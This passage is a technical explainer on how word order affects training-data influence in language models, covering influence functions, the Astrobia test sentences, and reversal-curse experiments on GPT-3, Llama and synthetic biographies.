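# Word order, training-data influence and the reversal curse in language models

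## How a language model learns from a document, and how influence is measured

An autoregressive language model is a neural network that reads text from left to right and learns to predict each next piece from the pieces before it. Most chatbots run on such models. Two 2023 papers found that what a model of this kind learns from a document depends heavily on the order of the information in it. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al.) estimated how much single documents contribute to a model's answers. The estimate dropped sharply when a document gave the two halves of a fact in the opposite order to the answer. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong et al.) named a related failure, in which a model trained only on "A is B" usually cannot produce A when prompted with B.

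Both results raise the question of whether a model learns what a text says or only the text's particular sequence of words. Answering that requires some understanding of how a document changes a model during training and how to measure the effect of one document among billions.

### Learning by predicting the next word

A model stores what it has learned in its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. A large model has billions of them. Training runs the network over a vast collection of documents, split into tokens (words or fragments of words), and adjusts the parameters to make the network give more probability to each token that actually comes next. For example, the sentence "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space", adapted from Berglund and colleagues, yields eight predictions if every word counts as one token.

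| What the model has read | What it must predict |
|---|---|
| (nothing yet) | Valentina |
| Valentina | Tereshkova |
| Valentina Tereshkova | was |
| Valentina Tereshkova was | the |
| Valentina Tereshkova was the | first |
| Valentina Tereshkova was the first | woman |
| Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman | in |
| Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in | space |

For each row the model assigns a probability to the word on the right, and the loss for that row is the negative logarithm of this probability. If the model gave "space" a probability of one half, the loss is about 0.7; if it gave one in a hundred, the loss is about 4.6. The loss on the whole document is the sum over the rows:

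L(z, θ) = −Σₜ log P(zₜ | z₁, …, zₜ₋₁; θ)

Here z is the document, zₜ is its t-th token and θ stands for the parameters. Training then computes the gradient of this loss, which gives, for each parameter, how fast the loss changes as that parameter increases. It then moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

Five of the eight rows train the model to predict a word of the description after the full name. No row trains it to predict the name from the description, because only "Valentina" comes before the surname and nothing comes before the first name. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026) make the same point in general terms in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*: training on "A is B" directly reinforces predicting B from a context that contains A, while the reverse question calls for a different conditional probability.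 A document that read "The first woman in space was Valentina Tereshkova" would train the model to predict the name from the description, because the name comes last.

Probability theory allows a model to give one of the two sentences a high probability and the other a low one, because they are different strings. However, Berglund and colleagues note that authors often vary the order of the elements in a sentence, so a collection of texts that contains a fact in one order is more likely to contain it in the other as well. A sufficiently good learner could pick up that regularity and apply it to new facts. Whether training on the eight predictions in the table also improves a ninth that is missing from it depends on how the model generalises, which the training objective alone does not determine.

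### Measuring the influence of one document

The influence of a document is the estimated change in a model's output if the developers had added that document to the training set. The direct way to measure this change is to train the model with and without the document and compare the outputs. That requires a full training run for each document, which is too expensive for a large model. An influence function is a formula that estimates the same change from gradients, without retraining. The technique comes from robust statistics, and Koh and Liang brought it into deep learning in 2017.

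Suppose training has ended at parameters θ that minimize the loss on the whole training set, and one extra document z is then added with a tiny weight ε. The gradient of its loss moves the parameters away from θ. As they move, the loss on the other documents rises, and its gradient opposes the change, more strongly in some directions than in others. The parameters settle where the two gradients cancel. The estimated shift is −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ), where ∇L(z, θ) is the gradient of the loss on the extra document and H is the Hessian, the matrix that describes how the overall loss curves in every direction. Adding one copy of a document to a set of N corresponds to ε = 1/N, and removing one corresponds to ε = −1/N. Because the estimate is linear in ε, the same calculation works for both.

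A shift in billions of parameters means little until someone asks what it does to a particular output. That output is the query: a prompt together with a completion. Grosse and colleagues take as their measurement f(θ) the logarithm of the probability that the model gives the completion after the prompt, and compute

influence of z ≈ −∇f(θ)ᵀ (G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

The formula has three factors.

- **The query gradient, ∇f(θ).** This records, for each parameter, how much the log-probability of the completion would rise if the parameter rose slightly.
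- **The inverse curvature matrix, (G + λI)⁻¹.** This converts a push on the parameters into a movement. Where the rest of the training data holds a parameter firmly, the movement is small; where the data leave it slack, the movement is large.
- **The document gradient, ∇L(z, θ).** This is the push that the document exerts, and it is the same gradient that training on the document would use.

The generalised Gauss–Newton matrix, G, is a substitute for H, which can be singular in a neural network, meaning that it has no inverse (Heo, Rosser and Kim, 2026, *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*). G has no negative curvature, so adding a small positive constant λ along its diagonal, called damping, guarantees that the inverse exists. The formula has a minus sign because a document helps when it lowers a loss and thereby raises a probability.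 Some papers drop the minus sign. For example, *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) measures the loss on the query instead of the log-probability and considers removing the document, so its formula has no minus sign, but a positive score still marks a helpful document.

An invented model with two parameters shows the arithmetic. Let the query gradient be (2, 1), so that raising either parameter makes the completion more likely, and let the document gradient be (−3, −1), so that raising either one lowers the loss on the document. Without any correction for curvature, the score would be 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7, nearly all of it from the first parameter. Now suppose the curvature is 6 for the first parameter and 0.5 for the second. The contributions become 6/6 = 1 and 1/0.5 = 2, so the score is 3, and most of it comes from the second parameter, which the other documents constrain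 less. If the document gradient were nonzero only for the first parameter and the query gradient only for the second, the score would be zero, even if the document looked relevant to a human reader. (In a real model the matrix also links different parameters, so the separation is rarely so clean.) A low score for a document that states the right fact can therefore mean that learning the document and answering the query depend on different parameters.

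The matrix is too large to compute directly. For the largest model that Grosse and colleagues studied, with 52 billion parameters, it would have more than 10²¹ entries. They approximated it with EK-FAC, which treats the network's layers separately and factors each layer's block of the matrix into much smaller matrices. They also included only the parameters of the multilayer perceptron layers, where earlier work had located factual knowledge. They multiply the query gradient by the inverse matrix once, so each candidate document then requires only its own gradient and a dot product. They can therefore score a sentence that was never in the training set, including one written for the purpose, and change a single feature of it to see how the score changes. The score is still an estimate, valid near the finished model's parameters, and a high score does not guarantee that a document has the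 property a researcher is looking for.

### Only the completion counts

The formula uses the loss on every token of the document, but only on the tokens of the query's completion. In the query "The first President of the United States was George Washington", Grosse and colleagues count only the tokens of "George Washington"; the words before them are context.

For the prompt "The first woman in space was" and the completion "Valentina Tereshkova", the measurement is the log-probability of "Valentina" after the prompt plus the log-probability of "Tereshkova" after the prompt and "Valentina". A training document in matched order, which presents the two parts of the fact in the same order as the query, contains both of these predictions. The sentence in the table is in flipped order and contains neither. Its closest match is the prediction of "Tereshkova" from "Valentina" alone. Training on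 that row could well make the completion more likely, because it strengthens the link between the first name and the surname, but it would do so whatever the rest of the sentence said about her. A flipped document can therefore have some positive influence without the model having connected the name to the fact. To check whether it has, one has to delete the rest of the sentence and see whether the score changes.

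### When a reversal is valid

A statement connects two things, A and B, through a relation such as "is the capital of", "is a child of" or "composed". Every relation has an inverse, which holds from B to A whenever the relation holds from A to B. The inverse of "is a child of" is "is a parent of", and the inverse of "composed" is the passive "was composed by". A reversed statement gives the same fact with B first, using the inverse relation. Jeon and colleagues write R for the relation and define a reversal as the step from "A R B" to "B R⁻¹ A". They add that the usual shorthand, "A is B" and "B is A", can mislead.

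It misleads because the word "is" has several meanings. In "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space", it expresses identity. The description fits exactly one person, and identity is symmetric, so the sentence stays true when the two sides are swapped. In "a dog is a mammal", the same word puts one class inside another. Swapping the sides gives "a mammal is a dog", which is false of cats; a valid inverse would be "mammals include dogs". A model that raised the probability of "B is A" after every "A is B" would learn many falsehoods, which Jeon and colleagues call over-reversal. For this reason, Berglund and colleagues wrote the fictitious descriptions in their experiments so that each fit only one individual.

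Even a valid inverse question may have more than one right answer. A mother may have several children, so "Who is her son?" can be harder to score fairly than "Who is his mother?". Berglund and colleagues tested GPT-4 on celebrities and their parents. They asked each question about a parent's child ten times, because the model might reasonably name a sibling, and counted at least one correct reply as a success.

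A model can fail a reversed question for two reasons. It may not have learned that "parent of" is the inverse of "child of", or it may handle the relation correctly but be unable to recall the particular fact in the reverse direction. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) tries to separate these causes using controlled training data. They are hard to distinguish in models trained on the open web, because nobody knows exactly which facts appeared in which order.

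### Wording, order and meaning

A text can vary in its wording, the order of its parts and its meaning, and a change in one does not determine whether the others change. Surface form means the wording and order, as opposed to the meaning.

| Pair of sentences | Wording | Order | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The first woman in space was Valentina Tereshkova" / "The first woman to leave the Earth was Valentina Tereshkova" | changed | same | same |
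| "The first woman in space was Valentina Tereshkova" / "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space" | same | changed | same |
| "The first woman in space was Valentina Tereshkova" / "The first woman in parliament was Valentina Tereshkova" | one word changed | same | changed |
| "The dog bit the mailman" / "The mailman bit the dog" | same | changed | changed |

The last pair comes from *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026), which uses a set of such sentences as controls. Sensitivity to word order is often necessary in English, because order shows who bit whom, and a model that ignored it would confuse the biter with the one bitten. The reversal curse concerns the second pair, in which the order changes but the meaning stays the same.

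To test the effect of word order, Grosse and colleagues wrote synthetic training sentences about fictional people and substances. They reworded some without changing the meaning, altered the facts in others, and flipped the order in a third group, then compared the influence of each on a fixed query. Testing these changes separately matters because a model might handle new wording but not new order, so a finding about order alone does not show that the model depends on surface form in general.

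### In-context and in-weights knowledge

A model can use information in its prompt, called in-context knowledge, or information that training has stored in its parameters, called in-weights knowledge. It has to retrieve in-weights knowledge without the fact appearing in the prompt.

The difference is large for reversal. Berglund and colleagues gave GPT-3 models three worked examples and a fictitious fact stated in one order, then asked for the fact in the other order. The models, which ranged from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, scored 100% in every case except one, where the smallest scored 96.67%. The task is easier than it may look, because the model only has to find the name in the prompt and copy it. Still, the result shows that these models can infer "B is A" from "A is B" when the sentence is in the prompt.

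The reversal curse concerns knowledge stored in a model's weights. Under Berglund and colleagues' strict definition, a model trained only on the name-first order and then given the description assigns the correct name no more probability than a random name. If the correct name became somewhat more likely, but still less likely than some other names, that would suggest the model had partly stored the fact in reverse.

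The contrast between the two kinds of knowledge does not hold for every model. *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (2025) reports an in-context version of the reversal curse in a GPT-2 model trained on tens of millions of tokens, a tiny amount by current standards. The test names a father and son in the prompt and compares the probabilities the model gives to the correct name and the other name. Mistral, a far larger model, does not seem to have this problem. Models therefore learn to reverse a sentence in the prompt through training, and an experiment on very small models may run into both this in-context failure and the ordinary reversal curse.

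## What happens to a document's influence when its word order is flipped

Grosse and colleagues, a team from Anthropic, the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, reported the finding in August 2023. They came across it by chance while scanning part of a pretraining corpus for the documents with the most influence on particular queries. The top documents for one query all gave their information in the same order, so the team wrote new sentences to test whether the order was responsible for their influence.

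### The pattern in real documents

The query was "The first President of the United States was George Washington", with only the name counted as the completion. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential documents included a passage on the presidential election of 1792, an essay on James Buchanan that runs into a list of presidents, a blog post about what American schools teach, and a passage on the handover of power from the first President, George Washington, to the second. In each, a phrase similar to "first President of the United States" came before Washington's name. For larger models, the phrasing of the top documents varied much more, but the order stayed the same.

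A list of top documents is weak evidence by itself. The passages are long and messy, and the one on the 1792 election contains both orders, since it also mentions the "second inauguration of George Washington as President of the United States", which puts the name before the office. The list also doesn't show how many flipped documents the scan covered. If most web pages mention the office before the name, most high-scoring pages would too, even if order had no effect on influence.

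### Six groups of test sentences

To isolate the effect of word order, Grosse and colleagues used two invented facts as queries. One was the prompt "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was" with the completion "Zorald Pfaff", and the other was "Gleem is composed of" with the completion "hydrogenium and oxium". A model has probably seen a famous real fact many times in both orders, so one more sentence may teach it little, whereas an invented fact requires it to learn a new association. Grosse and colleagues add that real facts produced similar patterns.

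For each query they wrote sentences in six groups and computed the influence of each sentence, without training the model on any of them.

| Group | Example | Influence on the Astrobia query |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded, same order | "Astrobia's first President was a man called Zorald Pfaff" | preserved |
| Completion removed | "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was" | near zero |
| Meaning changed | "The first ambassador to the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff" | reduced |
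| Irrelevant | "The lake froze early that year" | near zero |
| Order flipped | "Zorald Pfaff was the first President of the Republic of Astrobia" | significantly reduced, but above zero |
| Order flipped, relation removed | "Zorald Pfaff" | essentially the same as for the flipped sentence |

Only the flipped sentence comes from the paper; the other examples illustrate each group. Grosse and colleagues plot the scores, and the right-hand column follows their written description of the differences. The gleem sentences gave the same results. Their flipped versions put the two ingredients before the substance, and the last group removes the word "gleem".

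The first four groups show that the score depends on a sentence's content as long as the word order matches. Rewording a sentence leaves its influence intact, so the score does not depend on one exact string. A sentence that mentions the office but not its holder has almost no influence, so the right topic is not enough. Changing the meaning also lowers the score. The flipped sentence scores well below the rewordings, even though it states the same fact in nearly the same words as the query.

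A related analysis by Grosse and colleagues suggests why. They studied a real query with the same form as the gleem query, "Water is composed of hydrogen and oxygen". Each token in a document is first a target for the model to predict, then part of the context for predicting later tokens. They estimated each token's influence in these two roles separately. In the most influential document for the water query, on their 52-billion-parameter model, "water" was the most influential token as context and "hydrogen" was the most influential as a target.

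This is what one would expect if the document works by training the model to predict "hydrogen" after "water". A sentence that begins with hydrogen and ends with water does not contain that prediction. (Their own hypothesis is that the network handles the two roles in different layers.)

### Why removing the relation is the decisive control

The flipped sentences kept some influence. As with the sentence about Valentina Tereshkova, this could come from the name alone, because any text containing "Zorald Pfaff" strengthens the link between first name and surname. It could also mean that the model had connected the name to the office.

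Deleting the office, as in the sixth group, should lower the score only if the model had made that connection. Grosse and colleagues found that the score stayed essentially the same. They concluded that the remaining influence came from the string "Zorald Pfaff" and that the model had not transferred knowledge of the relation.

The control is especially clean because the model reads from left to right. The loss on a document is a sum over its tokens, so its influence is a sum too:

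influence of flipped sentence = (terms for predicting the name) + (terms for predicting the relation after the name)

The first group of terms does not depend on anything later in the sentence, because the model predicts each token only from the tokens before it. Cutting the sentence off after the name therefore removes the second group and leaves the first unchanged. If the total does not change, the second group must add up to roughly zero, which means that training the model to predict "the first President of the Republic of Astrobia" from "Zorald Pfaff" changes the parameters in a way that has almost no effect on the query.

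The same subtraction would not work in matched order. There the name comes last, so the model predicts it using the description as context, and deleting the description also changes the terms for the name. This is one reason to prefer deletion to a chart of influence per token. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repeats a warning from the Grosse paper that a token's score differs from the effect of deleting that token, because the network's activations at each position encode the words before it.

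The control shows only that the flipped sentence does not help the model get from the office to the name. The model could still learn something from the sentence, because it is in matched order for the query "Zorald Pfaff was", completed by the description of his office.

An invented name may also make the leftover influence look larger than it would for a familiar one. Yu and colleagues show that the gradient of the usual loss on a token equals (1 − p) times the gradient of an alternative loss, the negative log-odds −log[p/(1 − p)], where p is the probability the model already gives the token. The gradient is therefore close to zero when the model is nearly certain of the next token. Because the name is invented, p is close to zero for "Pfaff" after "Zorald", and the gradient is close to its full size. It would probably be smaller for "Washington" after "George".

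Actual training produces a comparable effect. *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025) describes a model that learned a single text with the keyword "vermilion" and then used the word for the colour of human skin, polluted water and sand. Of the measurements taken on the text before training, the probability that the model gave the keyword correlated most robustly with the size of this spillover. A text can therefore make its distinctive words more likely in contexts unrelated to the fact it states, and a flipped sentence keeps this kind of influence.

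The Grosse paper is inconsistent about how much influence a sentence keeps when its word order is flipped. In the abstract, Grosse and colleagues write that "influences decay to near-zero when the order of key phrases is flipped". In the body, they write that flipped sentences have "consistently lower influence", and they use "near-zero" only for irrelevant sentences and those without the completion. The abstract is accurate about the contribution of the relation, which is what remains after subtracting the influence of the name, but not about the total influence of a flipped sentence. For example, "Zorald Pfaff was the first President of the Republic of Astrobia" scores higher than an irrelevant sentence, such as one about the weather.

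### English and Mandarin

Grosse and colleagues found the same effect in translation. The prompt was a short English paragraph about playing frisbee with a dog, and the completion was its Mandarin translation. The 100 most influential documents consisted mostly of English statements followed by their Mandarin translations, and seldom the reverse. They then swapped the English and Mandarin text in these documents and measured their influence again.

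One such document is a set of sentences about the career of a singer and actress. It has nothing to do with dogs or frisbees, so its influence presumably comes from giving the model practice in translation.

| Version of the document | Influence |
|---|---|
| English followed by Mandarin (matched order) | 0.116 |
| Mandarin followed by English (flipped order) | 0.030 |
| Mandarin only | 0.020 |

The Mandarin-only version serves the same purpose as the bare name in the Astrobia test. It helps the model write Mandarin but gives it no practice translating from English. The flipped document scores only slightly higher.

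These scores are meaningful only when compared with those of other documents for the same query. For a query on the Gettysburg Address, a document that reproduces the speech scored 0.452 on the 52-billion-parameter model. For a query on the opening line of *Anna Karenina*, a book review that quotes the line in full scored 0.009. The completions differ in length and in how well the model already predicts them, and both affect the score, so the lower score does not mean the review is a worse match for its query.

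Grosse and colleagues state that the swap reduced influence by at least a factor of ten, but in their printed example it fell from 0.116 to 0.030, a factor of just under four. This is a second inconsistency, though the claim describes the top documents as a group, and a single document can differ from the group. They also note that some of the flipped scores could be random noise, in which case the exact ratio for those documents means little.

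Part of the gap may come from the Mandarin text. Subtracting the Mandarin-only score from the other two leaves 0.096 and 0.010, a ratio of nearly ten. This is only a rough guide because it assumes the Mandarin contributes the same amount in every version. That is doubtful, since a Mandarin sentence is easier to predict after its English original than without it. Still, the result fits the Astrobia test, where the flipped sentence had little influence beyond that of its completion text.

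The translation test has one weakness that the test on invented facts avoids. Grosse and colleagues selected the 100 documents with the highest scores, so almost any change to them would probably lower the scores somewhat. The Astrobia test controls for this with its reworded group, which shows that a sentence can change considerably without losing influence if its order stays the same. A comparable control for translation would be paraphrased documents that keep the English first. A tenfold or even fourfold drop seems too large for selection alone to explain, but the translation test leaves the size of the order effect less certain than its direction.

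The result held across model sizes, even though the larger models in the same paper were generally influenced by documents related to the query more in meaning than in wording.

### What later studies have tested

A limited search of arXiv found no later study that repeats the six-group test, whether with another estimator, on an openly available model or by retraining, though several studies test parts of it.

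*Fine-tuning on single sentences.* The nearest experiment is by Matelsky, Ungar and Kording (2024), in *Empirical influence functions to understand the logic of fine-tuning*. They measured influence directly instead of using the formula. They wrote sentences that relate invented entities to one another, and for each sentence they fine-tuned a separate copy of Phi-3, an open model with 3.82 billion parameters, on that sentence alone for a single pass. They then measured how much the average loss per token had changed on every other sentence. An influence function is meant to estimate this change, though here it was measured in fine-tuning rather than in pretraining.

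Training on a statement that one thing belongs to a class did not favour the correct direction over the reversed one. For example, learning that dogs are mammals had no stronger effect on "my dog is a mammal" than on "mammals are my dog". Similarly, after training on a chain of causal statements leading from A to Z, the model was no more likely to claim that A causes Z than that Z causes A. Putting the same information in the prompt corrected the direction for causes and partly corrected it for class membership.

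Grosse and colleagues found in 2023 that order made a large difference, whereas Matelsky and colleagues found that direction made hardly any. Two differences in design explain most of the apparent disagreement.

First, the two studies use different kinds of reversed sentences. "Zorald Pfaff was the first President of the Republic of Astrobia" is a true restatement of the original sentence, while "Mammals are my dog" is false. Matelsky and colleagues wanted the model not to make the reversal, whereas the Astrobia test checks whether it can.

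Second, Matelsky and colleagues measured the loss on whole sentences, including the names at the start, while Grosse and colleagues counted only the completion. Training on any sentence that contains two invented names makes both names more likely wherever they appear, so the loss on a whole sentence falls whether or not its order is flipped. The sixth Astrobia group isolated the same string effect, which fits Matelsky and colleagues' conclusion from their own data that influence depended strongly on words and weakly on meaning. The experiment therefore supports the finding about the name string, but it does not show how a flipped sentence affects the completion alone.

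Matelsky and colleagues also discuss a symmetry that is easy to confuse with insensitivity to word order. Under a common approximation to how large networks learn, training on sentence 1 changes the loss on sentence 2 by the same amount as training on sentence 2 changes the loss on sentence 1. The influence formula has this property too, if the researcher scores both sentences on all their tokens. If a and b are the two sentences' gradients and M is the inverse curvature matrix, then aᵀMb = bᵀMa, because M is symmetric.

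So the influence of "A is B" on "B is A" must equal the influence of "B is A" on "A is B". Order can still matter, because both influences can be small while the influence of "A is B" on a rewording of "A is B" is large. The Astrobia test measures this contrast. In practice, Matelsky and colleagues found that influences were roughly symmetric in a small image classifier but generally asymmetric in Phi-3.

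Other researchers trained models on one order and measured their answers instead of the influence. Berglund and colleagues read the influence results as a prediction that a pretrained model which had not seen facts in both directions would fail to generalise to both. *Mitigating Reversal Curse in Large Language Models via Semantic-aware Permutation Training* (2024) describes a test that separates the order of names from the choice of relation, which the Astrobia sentences could not do because they use the same relation in both orders. The researchers trained four models on facts about parents and children, two with the child's name first and two with the parent's name first, and asked each model eight questions. The models did considerably better on questions that kept the order of names from training, and the choice of relation ("child of" or "parent of") made a negligible difference.

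Two 2026 papers evaluate influence functions under controlled conditions, but neither isolates the effect of word order. Sindlinger and colleagues trained a GPT-2-type model on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia and used K-FAC, a simpler relative of the estimator in the 2023 paper, to find the ten most influential sentences for each of a set of facts. Of these sentences, 66% mentioned only one of the two entities in the fact, such as Paris without France, and only 19% mentioned both.

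They suggest this is partly reasonable, since single mentions are far more common in the corpus than joint ones. Their version of the score also favours very short texts, and 22% of the top sentences were fragments without a finite verb, such as datelines. Even so, an independent group using a different model found that text containing only half of a fact can rank among the most influential on the model's answer, much as the bare name did in the Astrobia test. The two results are only loosely comparable, because their category covers mentions of either entity, while the Astrobia control covers only the completion.

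They removed every sentence in which the two entities of a fact appeared together, in either order, and in many cases sentences with only one of them, then trained a second model on the remaining text. On Wikipedia, this model failed on 261 facts that the model trained on all the text had learned. Retraining after removing only the sentences in one order would show directly whether those sentences had supported the answer. However, 261 facts is a small sample to divide by order, and many facts in an encyclopedia probably appear in both orders.

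Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with about four billion parameters, on invented facts whose source documents they knew. One task taught the model that a new function always returns a particular value. They then checked how many of the true source documents each estimator ranked at the top. They varied the number of documents per fact, the number of facts, and whether there were distractors, which are documents in the same format as the query but about a different function.

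EK-FAC, the estimator that Grosse and colleagues used, recovered 70% of the source documents when each fact had one document and 45% when each had fifty, and distractors lowered its performance. TRAK, another estimator, fell from about 90% to below 10% over the same range, and to almost nothing with distractors. The authors traced much of the problem to averaging, which dilutes the evidence because only a few tokens in each document carry it. Using the negative log-odds loss and keeping only the highest-scoring tokens raised recall by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method.

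This affects the two kinds of evidence in the 2023 paper differently. The list of top documents for George Washington depends on an estimator finding the right passages among many long ones, the task on which Yu and colleagues saw the scores degrade. The Astrobia sentences avoid most of that difficulty because each is short, with little irrelevant text to average over, and the comparison is between versions of one sentence instead of thousands of unrelated documents. Since the choice of loss changes which tokens dominate a score, rerunning the six groups under the negative log-odds loss would be an easy way to test whether the size of the drop depends on the estimator.

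## What models can answer after training on one order

Influence scores are only estimates. A more direct test is to train a model on facts in one order and then question it. Berglund and colleagues did this with different models and different invented facts in September 2023, a few weeks after Grosse and colleagues published their influence results.

### Thirty invented celebrities

The first experiment used pairs of names and descriptions made up by GPT-4, such as Daphne Barrington and "the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", split at random into three groups of thirty. Training sentences put the name first for the first group and the description first for the second. Facts in the third group appeared in both orders, though never in the same document, to give the models examples of reversal to learn from. Thirty paraphrases of each fact in each order used for its group made 3,600 one-sentence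 documents.

They then fine-tuned GPT-3 on these sentences, which means that they continued the training of a finished model on new text. For each fact in the first two groups they wrote ten test prompts that were not in the training data, such as "Who is the composer of 'Abyssal Melodies'?", and counted a reply only if it matched the right answer exactly. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, gave these results:

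| Order in training | Question in matched order | Question in flipped order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | gives the description: 50.0% | gives the name: 0.0% |
| Description, then name | gives the name: 96.7% | gives the description: 0.1% |

The 50.0% is low partly because a description is harder to reproduce word for word than a name. The 0.0% is worse than chance, since picking one of the thirty correct names at random would score 3.3%. GPT-3 had probably learned which names come after descriptions, and the correct names never followed one in training.

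Training could make the correct name more likely without making it the model's first choice, and accuracy would not show this. Berglund and colleagues therefore also compared the log-probability of the correct name after its description with that of a random name from the training sentences. They tested three training runs for each of four sizes of GPT-3, the smallest with 350 million parameters. For each run they used a t-test, which compares two averages, and a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two whole distributions. Neither test showed a significant difference in any of the twelve runs.

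With only thirty facts, both tests could miss a slight benefit from the flipped sentences. However, in eleven of the twelve runs, the random name was on average slightly more likely than the correct one. This is weaker evidence than eleven independent results would be, because the runs share the same thirty facts. The comparison was also slightly unfair to the correct name if some of the random names came from the groups in which names followed descriptions. A very small benefit is therefore possible, but the data show no sign of one.

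### Remedies that did not work

Berglund and colleagues tried several ways to make the models generalise. They included paraphrases in the training data, because the same group had earlier found that rewording a fact helps a model to use it, and they included facts in both orders. Larger models did no better than small ones. Accuracy on flipped questions stayed near zero across twenty combinations of learning rate and batch size on the smallest GPT-3, and in a similar search on Llama-7b, Meta's seven-billion-parameter model.

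A larger version of the dataset had 40,000 documents, with 100 facts in each group and 100 paraphrases of each fact. When the description had come first in training, the smallest GPT-3 model gave the right name for a description 99.9% of the time. On questions that reversed the training order, it scored 0.0%, whether the name or the description had come first in training.

The last attempt changed the training method to prompt tuning, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and adjusts only a set of extra input vectors. The researchers tuned Llama-7b on thirty versions of a single fact about Daphne Barrington, then measured its loss on her name after her own description and after descriptions of other people. The loss was about the same in both cases, so the model had formed no link from the description to the name.

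The same GPT-3 models reversed the facts almost perfectly when the facts appeared in the prompt, so the difficulty of the question does not explain these failures.

### Instructions with the answer first

In their third experiment, Berglund and colleagues used pairs of questions and answers instead of facts about people. One pair was "What was your favorite book as a child?" and "Charlotte's Web". One dataset gave instructions in the form "Answer X with Y", where X is the question and Y the answer, and the other used "Answer with Y when you see X". Both forms mean the same thing.

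Each dataset had 1,100 question-answer pairs. For 1,000 of them, the training data included both the instruction and an example of the question followed by its answer, so that a model could learn to follow the instructions. The test used the other 100 pairs. Llama-1 models with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters answered correctly more than 80% of the time after question-first instructions and less than 7% of the time after answer-first ones.

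An accuracy of 7% is higher than random guessing among the trained answers would give. Berglund and colleagues explain that an answer is usually related in meaning to its question, so a model that gives any related answer from training will sometimes be right. They trained for up to twenty passes over the data, and accuracy varied between 0% and 7% without a consistent upward trend.

The experiment extends the effect to instructions, which don't state that two things are the same. GPT-3 may have failed earlier because it saw only thirty facts in both orders, too few to learn that reversal is allowed. This experiment weakens that explanation, because its models saw a thousand examples in both orders and still failed.

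### Models trained from scratch

GPT-3 and Llama had already trained on a large part of the web before fine-tuning, and a short fine-tuning run may store facts differently from the long training before it. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) avoided this problem by training small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. They reported their results days after Berglund and colleagues. Each biography gives the name before the facts, beginning with a sentence such as "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996" and going on to the person's birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work.

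The researchers divided the people into two halves. They trained the models on everyone's biography, but only for the first half did they add questions, with answers, that give some facts and ask for the name. They then tested the models on the same kind of question about the second half. This applies the remedy of showing other facts in both orders on a far larger scale, with up to 50,000 people as examples.

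Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on biographies that put the name first, then asked them to name a person from facts about that person. They tried ten forms of the question, some asking for the full name and some only for the first name, and accuracy was near zero. The models failed even the easiest form, which gave all six facts about a person and asked for the first name. They failed with every version of the biographies that kept the name first, including one with five differently worded biographies per person, shuffled sentences and the full name at the start of each sentence. The result was the same with the Llama and Mistral architectures, with fifty times as much data and with models more than five times as large.

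The failure on reversed questions is hard to attribute to poor learning. Models trained on five reworded and shuffled biographies per person answered forward questions, such as where someone was born, with an average accuracy above 96%, even for people whose questions they had never trained on. When Allen-Zhu and Li moved the name to a later sentence, so that some of the facts came before it, the models began to answer questions asking for the name. They point out that these questions are no longer reversed, because the facts also precede the name in the training text.

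Their work also shows that order matters within a forward question. In some versions of the biographies, the employer always came before the city where the person worked, and the employer determined the city. A model trained on these could give the employer and then the city almost perfectly, but did far worse when asked for the city and then the employer. A model could also give a full date of birth, starting with the month and day, but fail to give the year alone. Both questions begin with the person's name, as the training text did, so the difficulty is producing a later item without first producing the one that normally precedes it.

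Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that generative language models "cannot perform inverse knowledge search, period". Their evidence doesn't support a claim that strong, because they trained their models only on biographies written in a few sentence patterns. A model trained on millions of ordinary documents might have learned to reverse facts in general. GPT-3 was trained on such documents and still failed, which is better evidence on that point.

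### How the training results and the influence scores fit together

The training experiments agree with the influence scores, though they could easily have disagreed. The scores apply to a very small change, so a flipped sentence with a negligible score might still have made the right name the most likely answer after enough repetition. In the GPT-3 experiments with ten passes over the data, the model trained on each one-directional fact 300 times, once per paraphrase in each pass. Its accuracy on the flipped questions stayed near 0%, so the small effects did not add up to anything useful.

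The influence scores avoid a weakness in the fine-tuning experiments. Those experiments trained GPT-3 on a few thousand similar sentences about invented people, which are unlike normal training text and may have taught it to follow any description with one of a few dozen names. That cannot explain the result of Grosse and colleagues, who scored their sentences against models that had gone through ordinary pretraining. Berglund and colleagues acknowledge that their own first experiment relies on fine-tuning and synthetic data, and that the influence study relies on private models and a series of approximations, though they find the approximations convincingly justified.

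The comparison with a random name also serves the same purpose as the bare "Zorald Pfaff" in the Astrobia test. Training on thirty invented celebrities makes all their names more likely, and comparing two names from the same training set controls for that. In both studies, the flipped sentence had no detectable benefit beyond that of the name alone.

Neither approach adequately covers facts that many real documents state in different ways. Nearly all the evidence so far comes from invented people and short sentences. The main exceptions are the George Washington and translation queries.

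### Celebrities and their parents

The second experiment in the 2023 paper used real facts. Berglund and colleagues took the 1,000 most popular celebrities on the film database IMDb and asked GPT-4 who their parents were. GPT-4 identified the parent 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 child-parent pairs. They then gave it each parent's name and asked for a child. It named the celebrity 33% of the time according to the paper's text, or 28% according to a figure caption. For instance, GPT-4 named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name Cruise as her son.

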